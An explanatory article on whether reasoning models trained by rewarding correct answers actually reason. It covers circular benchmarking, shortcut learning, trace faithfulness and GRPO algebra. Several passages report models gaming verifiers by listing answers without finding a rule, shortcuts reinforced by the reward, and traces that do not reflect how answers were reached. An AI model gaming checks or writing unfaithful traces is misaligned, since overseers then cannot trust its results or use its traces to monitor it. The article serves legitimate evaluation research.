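# Testing whether reasoning models reason when their training already rewards correct answers

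## How reasoning models are trained, and where the circularity arises

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a language model trained to write out intermediate text before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and researchers mostly judge them by counting correct final answers. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model worked the answers out or reached them in some other way that the training rewarded just as well.

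A small arithmetic problem shows how this happens. Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives 5 pens away. How many pens does she have left? The answer is 19.

### What the reward scores

Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of text until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text plausibly. After Maya's problem, it may write "19", but it may also write a second problem about pencils, since exercise sheets contain both. The *base model* is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study. In some studies, developers have already tuned it to follow instructions.

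Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt many problems and makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Each attempt consists of a *reasoning trace* (the intermediate text, or chain of thought) and a final answer. The term "reasoning trace" does not imply that the text describes how the model got its answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. When a program can check correctness, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced.

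The checking programs are simple. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like Maya's, the *Tulu 3* checker takes the last number in the output and compares it with the stored answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later open recipe, compares mathematical answers using algebra software and runs code against test cases. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the extracted answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward.

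The split between the scored and unscored parts of a model's output is clearest in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its model. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. An accuracy reward depends on the answer, and an equally weighted format reward depends on whether the tags are in place. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to constrain that content because it hypothesized that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. With this training, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

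DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem, 16 in these runs, and gives attempt *i* an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model makes four attempts at Maya's problem, and we ignore the format reward.

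| Reasoning trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 6 = 25, and 25 − 5 = 19 | 19 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Packs of pens, so this needs care | 19 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 18 | 18 | 0 | −1.73 |

The valid derivation, the two errors that happen to cancel and the empty remark all earn the same credit. *ASTERISM* (2026), a paper on models that read images, points out that GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the last attempt loses credit for its correct multiplication as well as its bad subtraction. Over thousands of problems, some of this evens out, because errors seldom cancel and a model that multiplies badly will usually lose credit. But if the model can get 19 without the trace, the empty remark does not lower its reward.

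Models fairly often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a human check of solutions to 146 olympiad-level problems. The final answer was right in 117 of them, but the checkers found sound reasoning in only 58 of those. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used another model, Claude, as the judge, and it found flawed reasoning in about 26% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The two figures are not directly comparable because the problems, models and judges all differ. Neither figure shows that the reward caused the flaws, since a model may write bad steps before any reinforcement learning. But outcome rewards credit any path to the right answer, as *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) notes, so they do not discourage bad steps when the answer is right.

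Full training pipelines are more complicated than this. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping R1's traces in one language, which affects the trace but not its logic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes usually scoring easily verified tasks with rule-based checks and test cases, and using a model to grade outputs on other tasks against a rubric. In mathematics and code, where most claims about machine reasoning originate, the reward still depends mainly on checking the answer.

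### How the argument goes round in a circle

The circular argument has three steps:

1. Training makes outputs that end in a correct answer more probable, whatever produced the answer.
2. The test counts outputs that end in a correct answer.
3. Someone reads the high count as proof that the model reasons.

The last step would follow if reasoning were the only way to get the answers right. Training gives grounds to doubt this, because it strengthens any method that earns reward. For example, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models trained with RLVR passed a check on a rule-finding task by listing the answer for each example, without finding any rule.

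Circularity is simplest when the test score measures what training rewarded. *Tulu 3* trained on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K and then reported the GSM8K test score, which rose from 84.3 to 87.6 for the model with 8 billion parameters. The test problems were new to the model, but they were of the same kind as the training problems and were checked in the same way. Reporting this score is not improper, and the gain is real, but it is a gain in the quantity that training maximised.

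A large part of a benchmark score can come from how much a model has practised the task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models that had only been pretrained. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant examples, the gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. When they fine-tuned only the older models, those models beat their untuned versions by a margin similar to the original gap. The fine-tuning was supervised, with no reinforcement learning, and the study tested which models are better, not whether any of them reasons.

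Grading the trace instead of the answer doesn't remove the circularity if the grader relies on the answer. A grading model can solve Maya's problem itself, get 19, see that the solution also ends in 19, and pass it despite the step "4 × 6 = 25". In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models mathematical solutions with invalid steps and right answers. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but as graders they marked down between 25.2% (o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions. A grade meant to assess the steps can therefore depend in large part on whether the answer is right. The 26% figure from *Beyond Correctness* may be too low for this reason, since a model did the judging.

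Circularity can also arise later, when researchers add their measure of reasoning to the reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures that do not depend on whether the answer is right. *Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's answer changes when the researchers cut its trace short, averaged over every possible cutoff point. *Sufficiency* is whether another reader could recover the answer from the trace alone. While the reward covered only answers, training put no direct pressure on either measure, and both fell on many tasks. Yu and colleagues then added the two measures to the reward, and both rose with no loss of accuracy. The traces may have improved, but the higher scores can't establish that, just as the GSM8K score can't establish reasoning, because training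 now rewarded those scores directly.

### How little a right answer tells after training

A likelihood ratio measures the loss by comparing how probable a piece of evidence is under two hypotheses. One is that the model reasons its way to the answer. The other is that it uses a *shortcut*, a method that gives right answers on the tested problems without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

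These figures are invented for illustration. Before training, a reasoner gets 80% of problems like Maya's right and a shortcut user gets 20%. A right answer is therefore 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 times as likely to come from a reasoner, and someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of reasoning at 80%. Training rewards right answers until the reasoner succeeds 95% of the time and the shortcut user 90%. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and a right answer moves the same person from 50% to about 51%. It would take 26 right answers in a row, treated as independent, to shift the odds as much as one did before training.

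Wrong answers keep more of their value as evidence than correct answers do. After training, the reasoner fails 5% of the time and the shortcut user 10%, so a failure is still twice as likely if the model uses the shortcut.

A test of 1,000 problems would clearly distinguish a 95% solver from a 90% solver if those rates were known, but in practice nobody knows them. A score of 93% fits a slightly weak reasoner about as well as it fits a well-practised shortcut, and more training can raise the shortcut's rate again. Even for a reasoner that never errs, the likelihood ratio for a right answer can't exceed 1 divided by the shortcut's success rate, or 1.11 when that rate is 90%. Better evidence has to come from problems on which the shortcut would do badly, or from observing something other than the answer.

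Even starting odds may well be too low. If shortcuts that work across thousands of varied problems are rare, training will mostly produce models that reason, and the prior probability that a model reasons should be high. But the claim that training mostly produces such models needs evidence other than the score.

### Why fresh problems of the same kind do not help

Researchers normally guard against false success by holding some problems back from training. This catches a model that has memorised the training answers, but not one that uses a shortcut that also works on the held-back problems. Suppose every problem in Maya's collection has the same structure, and the model multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third. Changing the names and numbers doesn't change its success rate. But if the story changes so that Maya has 5 pens and buys 4 packs of 6, the model's method gives 5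 × 4 − 6 = 14, when the right answer is 29.

The problem predates reasoning models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout could not have exposed this, since a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same output on all of them.

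Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something comparable in language models. On two question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did not significantly outperform older ones in the original format, where the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models did lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with all the options listed. Because the questions had not changed, memorised test items are an unlikely explanation, and practice with the format is a better one.

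### Testing the model before the reward

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that testing the base model instead, before any reward for right answers has shaped it, has a serious problem of its own. By a base model they mean one with only pretraining, without even instruction tuning. Such a model is trained to produce plausible text, which is correct only incidentally. They compare it to a medical classifier built to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If that classifier predicts patients' gender badly, its mistakes show little about how a classifier built to predict gender would err. A base model might even continue a quiz question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, because textbooks contain such passages. A program that extracts the first letter would record this as a reasoning error, even though the model was not trying to answer correctly.

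They back this with an experiment on 13 open-weight base models. Half of the 15,200 prompts set up a valid inference, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". The other half changed the second premise to "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. A simple copying pattern (take the name that has appeared only once, then repeat the words that followed it) completes the valid prompts correctly and the invalid ones fallaciously. Most of the models followed this pattern on most prompts of both kinds. Chan and colleagues read the outputs of the few that did not by hand, and found muddled tenses and mixed-up predicates rather than recognition of the fallacy. This interpretation is plausible, though it rests on inspection rather than a count.

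They conclude that correctness becomes a fair measure only after post-training, the stage in which developers optimise a model to carry out instructions successfully. Before that stage, nobody can tell whether a model is unable to reason or has failed to attempt the task, a problem they call the "instruction-following confound".

They answer several objections. They argue that good pretraining data does not close the gap, because good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose. Another objection is that the boundary between pretraining and post-training is fuzzy now that instruction data is mixed into pretraining. They reply that pretraining still does not deliberately exclude faulty reasoning, whereas post-training selects for success. They accept steering a base model to follow instructions at inference time as a possible control for the confound, but leave it to the researcher to show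 that it works. They also grant that base-model scores help predict scores after post-training, but add that an improvement between the two stages may reflect better reasoning or merely better compliance, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

Chan and colleagues avoid the dispute over what genuine reasoning is, and they do not argue that post-training makes correct answers circular evidence. But their argument and the circularity argument together create a dilemma. A wrong answer before post-training shows little, because the model may not have been trying to answer correctly. Once a model has been trained on outcome rewards, its right answers show little about reasoning, because the training selected for them however the model reached them. The reward did not influence a base model's right answers, and the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored on AIME before this training is hard to attribute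 to luck, since the answers are numbers and not multiple choice. However, a base model's right answers can also come from shortcuts, as the copying pattern shows.

High scores remain good evidence for the more modest claim that a model can solve problems of the kind tested. R1-Zero's rise to 77.9% is a large gain in the ability to answer competition problems, however the model reaches its answers. The same goes for *Tulu 3* on word problems it had not seen. Someone who only needs correct answers to similar problems can rely on such scores.

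## Deciding which claim about reasoning to test

When people say that a model reasons, some mean only that it solves the kind of problems tested. Others mean that its written steps are logically correct, that it uses those steps to reach the answer, or that its internal computation follows a general method. These claims need different tests. Researchers who don't choose between them can easily claim to have shown the most interesting one when they have tested only the easiest.

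### Four things people mean by "the model reasons"

Maya's problem (4 packs of 6 pens, 5 given away, 19 left) is enough to tell the claims apart.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves new problems of a stated kind | Right answers to problems of that kind that are absent from its training data | Wrong answers, when the model clearly understood the task |
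| Its written steps are valid (*trace validity*) | A checker who ignores the final answer finds that every step follows | A step such as "4 × 6 = 25", even if the answer is 19 |
| Its written steps affect the answer (*causal importance*) | Changing 24 to 26 in the trace changes the answer to 21 | The answer stays at 19 whatever happens to the trace |
| Its internal process follows a general method | Success where shortcuts would fail, and internal computations that match the method | The errors a shortcut would produce, such as 14 when Maya starts with 5 pens |

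Solving problems doesn't require valid steps, as the olympiad solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning showed. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test by the same group. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question-answering problems that split into checkable sub-problems. Both training sets had right answers, but one had correct traces and the other had incorrect traces. Models trained on correct traces often gave right answers after incorrect traces, and models trained on incorrect traces answered more accurately than they did. Correct traces did not guarantee right answers either.

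Valid steps may also have no effect on the answer. A model that has memorised the answer 19 can still write a valid derivation of it. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cites a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The same essay cites an experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace, so text can affect the answer without being a valid argument.

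Even a model with all three of these properties might lack a general method. A model that uses the multiply-then-subtract shortcut from the previous section can write "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19" and take its answer from those steps. Every step is valid, and if a researcher changes 24 to 26, the answer becomes 21. But the model still fails when the story begins with the pens Maya already has.

A bad trace doesn't rule out a good internal method either. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use the analogy of Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech limited other people's access to his reasoning but not the reasoning itself. A model might likewise compute the answer properly but write an irrelevant trace. It might also use the right method but make an arithmetic mistake, so wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks the method unless the errors follow a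 pattern.

How strongly a correct answer suggests reasoning also depends on which problems the model has already seen. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work out the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. They call the second case "comprehension" and reserve "memorization" for near-exact recall of text. Both models count as having solved the problem, but only the first model's answer gives much reason to suspect reasoning.

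### Defining reasoning before measuring it

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, argue that researchers studying AI reasoning often don't state what they are measuring. Their first demand is that researchers "define, then measure" by stating an operational definition, which specifies what to observe, and then justifying their test against it. They don't require everyone to use the same definition, and they leave open whether current models reason.

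Their own definition treats reasoning as a process in which a system selects rules and applies them to its existing beliefs and the available evidence, updating its beliefs as it goes. At step *t* the system has a state made up of beliefs B, evidence E and rules R:

S_t = ⟨B_t, E_t, R_t⟩

B_(t+1) = r(B_t, E_(t+1)), where r is one of the rules in R_t

In Maya's problem, the evidence is the story. One rule multiplies packs by pens per pack, producing the belief that she had 24 pens. Another subtracts the pens she gave away, producing the belief that she has 19. The system can learn its rules from data, and "meta rules" can revise them along the way, so the definition doesn't require a programmer to write them.

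A step is *valid*, in their sense, if it comes from applying one of the current rules exactly. It is *sound* if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are also true. Someone who misreads the packs as holding 8 pens and arrives at 27 has reasoned validly but unsoundly. A step can be valid however the system picks its rules, even at random. Unlike trace validity, which is a property of the text, this kind of validity is a property of the process that produces the answer.

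Their "reasoning zombie" illustrates that difference. It is a system that behaves outwardly like a reasoner, and could even write a flawless trace, but lacks the internal mechanisms for valid reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch think a perfect zombie, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, is purely theoretical. They argue that imperfect ones already exist and that researchers can often tell them from reasoners. No behavioural test could expose a perfect zombie, so these tests have to look for circumstances in which an imperfect one behaves differently from a reasoner. The slides for their July 2026 conference talk, *What is AI reasoning?*, keep the definition and the contrast but don't use the word "zombie".

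### Whether exact rules fit people or networks

Lawrence and Maasch require a system to execute each rule exactly, every time, a standard people don't meet. If a student sets up Maya's problem correctly and then writes "4 × 6 = 25", she has not applied the rule for multiplication, so by that standard the step isn't reasoning. Most teachers would say she reasoned and made a slip.

Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about human reasoning, but the issue still matters because most people will hear "the model reasons" as a comparison with people. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) cites a distinction between formal reasoning, which follows a set of rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) notes that people sometimes work through problems using learned heuristics whose principles they don't understand.

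The definition can accommodate much of this. Its rules may cover approximation and uncertainty, so a rule of thumb counts if the person applies it consistently. Requiring exactness therefore excludes slips but not informal methods as such.

This flexibility means the definition can't separate reasoning from shortcuts until the researcher says which rules the model is supposed to follow. Lawrence and Maasch's examples of valid reasoning include a simple program that predicts each next word from counts of word pairs. A program that answers "4" to every question also qualifies. They acknowledge this, and say that fitting the formal definition is not necessarily meaningful in itself. The shortcut for Maya's problem qualifies too, because a model that always uses it applies a rule exactly, even though the rule is false for some stories. Their checklist also requires a domain-specific definition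 and a useful, nontrivial process, and in practice these requirements determine what counts as reasoning more than the formal definition does.

Observing exact rule application in a neural network is harder still. A network's internal state is a large array of numbers, and researchers have to establish which of them represent "24 pens" and which operation turned that into 19. Nwadike and colleagues note that many leading developers don't share their models' weights or internal activations, so outside researchers often can't start. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds that researchers who can look inside have mainly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as handling facts about Paris or doing addition. A mechanism for addition would help explain one line of Maya's solution, but it wouldn't show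 how the model decided to subtract.

Even with full access to a model, researchers can't prove that it *always* applies a rule, because they can only examine a finite number of cases. But they can refute the claim with one clear failure, provided they named the rule beforehand. Under Lawrence and Maasch's checklist, researchers who lack proof should say so and support their hypothesis with rigorous experiments.

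Nwadike and colleagues instead define reasoning as a search in which the system chooses each step based on the previous result and stops when it meets a condition that also depends on what it has found. They argue that one pass through a standard language model can't do this in general, because the pass has a fixed number of layers and a search may need any number of steps. Writing intermediate text lets the model record partial results and continue from them. This explains why a trace could help, but it doesn't establish whether a particular trace is valid.

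The same system can count as reasoning under one definition and not under the other. A program that always multiplies and then subtracts is reasoning according to Lawrence and Maasch, who hold that search is neither necessary for reasoning nor the same thing. According to Nwadike and colleagues it isn't, because nothing about its steps or its stopping point depends on what it finds along the way. No experiment on the program could settle whether it reasons, because everyone already knows exactly what it does.

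### Checking that a test measures the claim

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things such as personality that they can't observe directly. Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, compares three accounts of it:

- On the causal account, the property must really exist in the test-taker, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.
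- On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores.
- On the nomological account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, a property gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other properties and to observable results.

Freiesleben prefers the network account to the causal and inferential accounts. The causal account requires evidence that a language model contains something identifiable as reasoning, and interpretability research hasn't supplied it. The inferential account doesn't require such evidence, but it gives little help in deciding what counts as reasoning.

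Researchers would build the network before the test. Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solving syllogisms, and planning. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task and check that different benchmarks for the same task agree. They would then combine the scores and check whether the abilities are related as the theory predicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

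Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either a test is bad or the human theory is wrong for language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. The theory may also need revising, but starting from it keeps "reasoning" close to the meaning readers will expect.

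This is a better plan than calling one mathematics score "reasoning", but it has a weakness when models are trained on outcome rewards. If developers reward right answers on sequences, syllogisms and planning problems, the scores can rise together even if the model has learned a separate shortcut for each. Freiesleben accepts that agreement between theory and data doesn't establish a common cause. The remedy is to include predictions that the reward doesn't particularly help the model meet. For example, a model that understands Maya's story should do about as well when the numbers come in a different order.

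For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

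Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks scored outputs at least partly by exact matching, which compares an output with a stored answer, and 40.7% used nothing else. Many outcome rewards also work by exact matching.

These figures call for some caution. When a second reviewer coded a sample of 46 papers, agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends just as reasoning models were appearing.

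In their worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the collection of problems like Maya's, generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which is the step from the first row of the table to one of the others. GSM8K's creators describe the problems as a way to probe informal reasoning, and say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring those two separately and keeping arithmetic from affecting the score.

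### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that the text needn't mean anything to a human reader, so a sensible-looking trace is no reason to trust an answer. They don't deny that producing the text improves accuracy or that it can be meaningful. They speculate that it works like an addition to the prompt, making a right answer more likely, and that it could do so without being readable.

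Two of their group's studies with people support the warning about trust. In one, R1's long traces were better than more readable alternatives for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least interpretable. In the other, participants who couldn't check the answers were more likely to accept wrong ones when they saw a trace or a summary of it.

The evidence about the models is narrower, because much of it, including the question-answering experiment and related work on mazes, comes from models that researchers trained on chosen traces. It shows that those models can give good answers without correct traces, but not that a large reasoning model ignores a correct trace when it writes one. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

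Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told the magazine that the chances are "not very high" that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces, meaning traces that reflect how the model got its answer. Researchers can test this prediction about training without deciding what reasoning is.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a middle position. She says reasoning models work, but their traces aren't necessarily faithful and much of the text in them can be removed. Whether this matters depends on the use. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, is useful although nobody knows exactly how it gets its results. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because that lets people trust a system when they can't easily check its results.

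Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI considers it more productive to discuss what the models can do. He has a strong case, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He also dismisses some of the critical research, including Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper, as wrong or out of date. His priority is sensible for someone who wants a theorem. A proof is also an unusual answer because it is correct only if its steps are valid, so checking it means checking an argument. That check doesn't cover the trace that led to the proof, which could still be muddled.

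But Bubeck also told the magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI had released. This is a claim about process, and the theorem doesn't establish it. The released document was a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders can't use it to check the original steps, let alone test whether changing them would have changed the proof. Kambhampati's rival working hypothesis is that the models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. That hypothesis also needs evidence about the process.

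The claim to test should depend on what someone wants to rely on. A mathematician with a proof checker only needs the model to solve problems. A teacher who gives students the model's worked solutions needs valid steps, and it hardly matters whether the model used them. A safety team that reads traces to find out why a model acted needs the traces to be causally important, though a trace can affect the answer and still leave out the real reason. Anyone who plans to use the model on unfamiliar problems, with no way to check the answers, is relying on it to have a general method.

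## Working out what an answer-only reward should do to the reasoning

Suppose researchers train a model by rewarding only correct answers, and the share of its attempts with valid traces rises from 20% to 40%. The reward could have produced the whole increase by making the model drop attempts that never end in a correct answer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons better. To interpret it, the researchers need to know what the reward alone should have done. They need to work that out before they see the result, because almost any result seems predictable afterwards.

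Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that most discussion of why traits spread during reinforcement learning relies on qualitative arguments, and introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make them spread. A little algebra gives a first prediction of how an answer-only reward affects trace validity.

### Why the reward could favour valid steps

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It makes an attempt more probable only if this advantage is positive. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this favours valid reasoning even though the reward never depends on the trace.

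They divide attempts according to whether the trace is correct, by which they mean logically accurate and complete. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- *p* is the share of attempts with a valid trace.
- α is the chance that an attempt with a valid trace ends in a right answer. It can be below 1 because a model may reason well and then garble the answer's format.
- β is the chance that an attempt with an invalid trace ends in a right answer.

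A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so valid traces earn α on average and invalid ones earn β. The mean reward is therefore

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and the standard deviation, σ, is √(μ(1 − μ)). In a large group, the average advantages are

valid traces: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

invalid traces: (β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ

Everything here except α − β is positive, so the signs depend only on which kind of trace succeeds more often. Training makes valid traces more probable and invalid ones less probable if α is larger than β, and does the opposite if β is larger. Here are both cases, with α = 0.9 and p = 0.2.

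| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Average advantage of valid traces | +0.97 | −0.17 |
| Average advantage of invalid traces | −0.24 | +0.04 |

In the first case, the reward works as Wen and colleagues hope. In the second, the model answers correctly 94% of the time, but training is slowly removing its valid reasoning.

The theorem covers only the problems used in training. Wen and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on other problems.

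### Whether valid traces really succeed more often

The assumption that α is larger than β is close to what the two sides dispute. Sceptics suspect that models often get right answers without valid steps, which would mean that β is high. Wen and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that pretraining gives models "strong logical priors". They acknowledge that it may fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer, in which case training may reinforce the incorrect trace.

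For hard problems with open-ended answers, the assumption is plausible, since a botched derivation will rarely arrive at the right number by luck. Multiple choice is riskier. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model β for a question with *n* options as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to pick the right option despite flawed reasoning. Pure guessing gives β = 0.5 with two options and 0.1 with ten. But if the wrong options are obviously silly, *s* can be close to 1 no matter how many there are.

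Guo and colleagues tested this by cutting questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, down to two options and training two models on them. Llama-3.1-8B later scored 49.4% on ten-option questions when trained with the least tempting wrong option, and 52.4% when trained with a randomly chosen one. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% and 46.7%. Training with the most tempting wrong option improved on random choice by less than a point in both models. The formula also suggests that adding options should help, but matching the number of options to the test mattered more. Easy elimination therefore makes training less effective, but these scores measure only answers, so they don't show what happened to the traces.

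A more direct check is to grade a sample of traces before training, including those with wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, α is larger than β exactly when valid traces are more common among the right answers than among all attempts. In both cases above, valid traces make up 20% of all attempts, but they make up 43% of the right answers in the first case and 19% in the second. Researchers who grade only the traces with right answers can't tell these cases apart, because they don't know the share of valid traces among all attempts.

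### A good shortcut inside a bad average

Even when α is larger than β, the theorem can mislead because it puts every invalid trace in one category. In the first case, invalid traces succeed 30% of the time. Suppose these consist of two kinds. Traces that use a shortcut make up 30% of all attempts and succeed 80% of the time, and muddled traces make up 50% of all attempts and never succeed.

| | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average advantage |
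|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Shortcut | 30% | 80% | +0.77 |
| Muddle | 50% | 0% | −0.85 |

The group's mean reward is still 0.42, and invalid traces still have a negative advantage on average. But training reinforces the shortcut, because its 80% success rate is far above that mean.

The shortcut may even spread faster than valid reasoning at first. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its weight relative to the alternatives) grows under GRPO in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage. That product is 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23 for the shortcut and 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.19 for valid reasoning. In the report, using frequency and advantage together gave more accurate predictions of how behaviours change during training, but it studied behaviours relevant to alignment, not the validity of mathematical steps.

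Suppose training eliminates the muddle and leaves the other two in their original ratio. Valid traces rise from 20% to 40% of attempts, as the theorem predicts, and accuracy doubles from 42% to 84%, but the shortcut still produces 57% of the right answers. The success rate of invalid traces, β, rises from 30% to 80% because the muddle, which never produced a right answer, is gone. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training reduces spurious correlations, but selection among invalid traces pushes it up.

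With the mean at 84%, the shortcut's reward is finally below average, giving it a slightly negative advantage of about −0.11. With enough training, valid reasoning should then become the dominant pattern. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified model that first picks a reasoning pattern and then answers. Each pattern has a fixed success rate, and nothing penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Training eventually settles on the pattern with the highest success rate. A second-best pattern that succeeds more often than average at the start can delay this. Their upper bound on the delay may grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer at the start, though the real delay could be much shorter. If the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, it is the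 best pattern, so training settles on it.

Chen, Li and Zou sorted traces into patterns by features such as how often the model checked its work. In one task, the model had to reach a target number by adding and subtracting numbers from a list. After training, it mostly used the pattern with the highest success rate, while each pattern's success rate barely changed. This supports the idea that training selects for success. But the patterns were styles of solution, and the researchers didn't test whether the favoured ones were more valid.

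Results from real training runs are mixed. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed steps in traces with right answers. In the three models they examined before training, between 20% and 40% of these traces were flawed. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer-only reward, and accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at around 30%. We would expect this from the shortcut example, though other explanations are possible. When Ding and colleagues instead treated flawed traces as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually scored higher on the AIME competition. They concluded that flawed traces help early in training and hinder it later.

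*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a less favourable result for models that read images as well as text. Training on answers raised accuracy, but a stricter score that also assessed the reasoning didn't change, because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common. Wen and colleagues had better results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The share of its right answers that had valid traces rose from the first steps of training, on both easy and hard training questions. The models and graders differ too much between these studies to say which result is typical.

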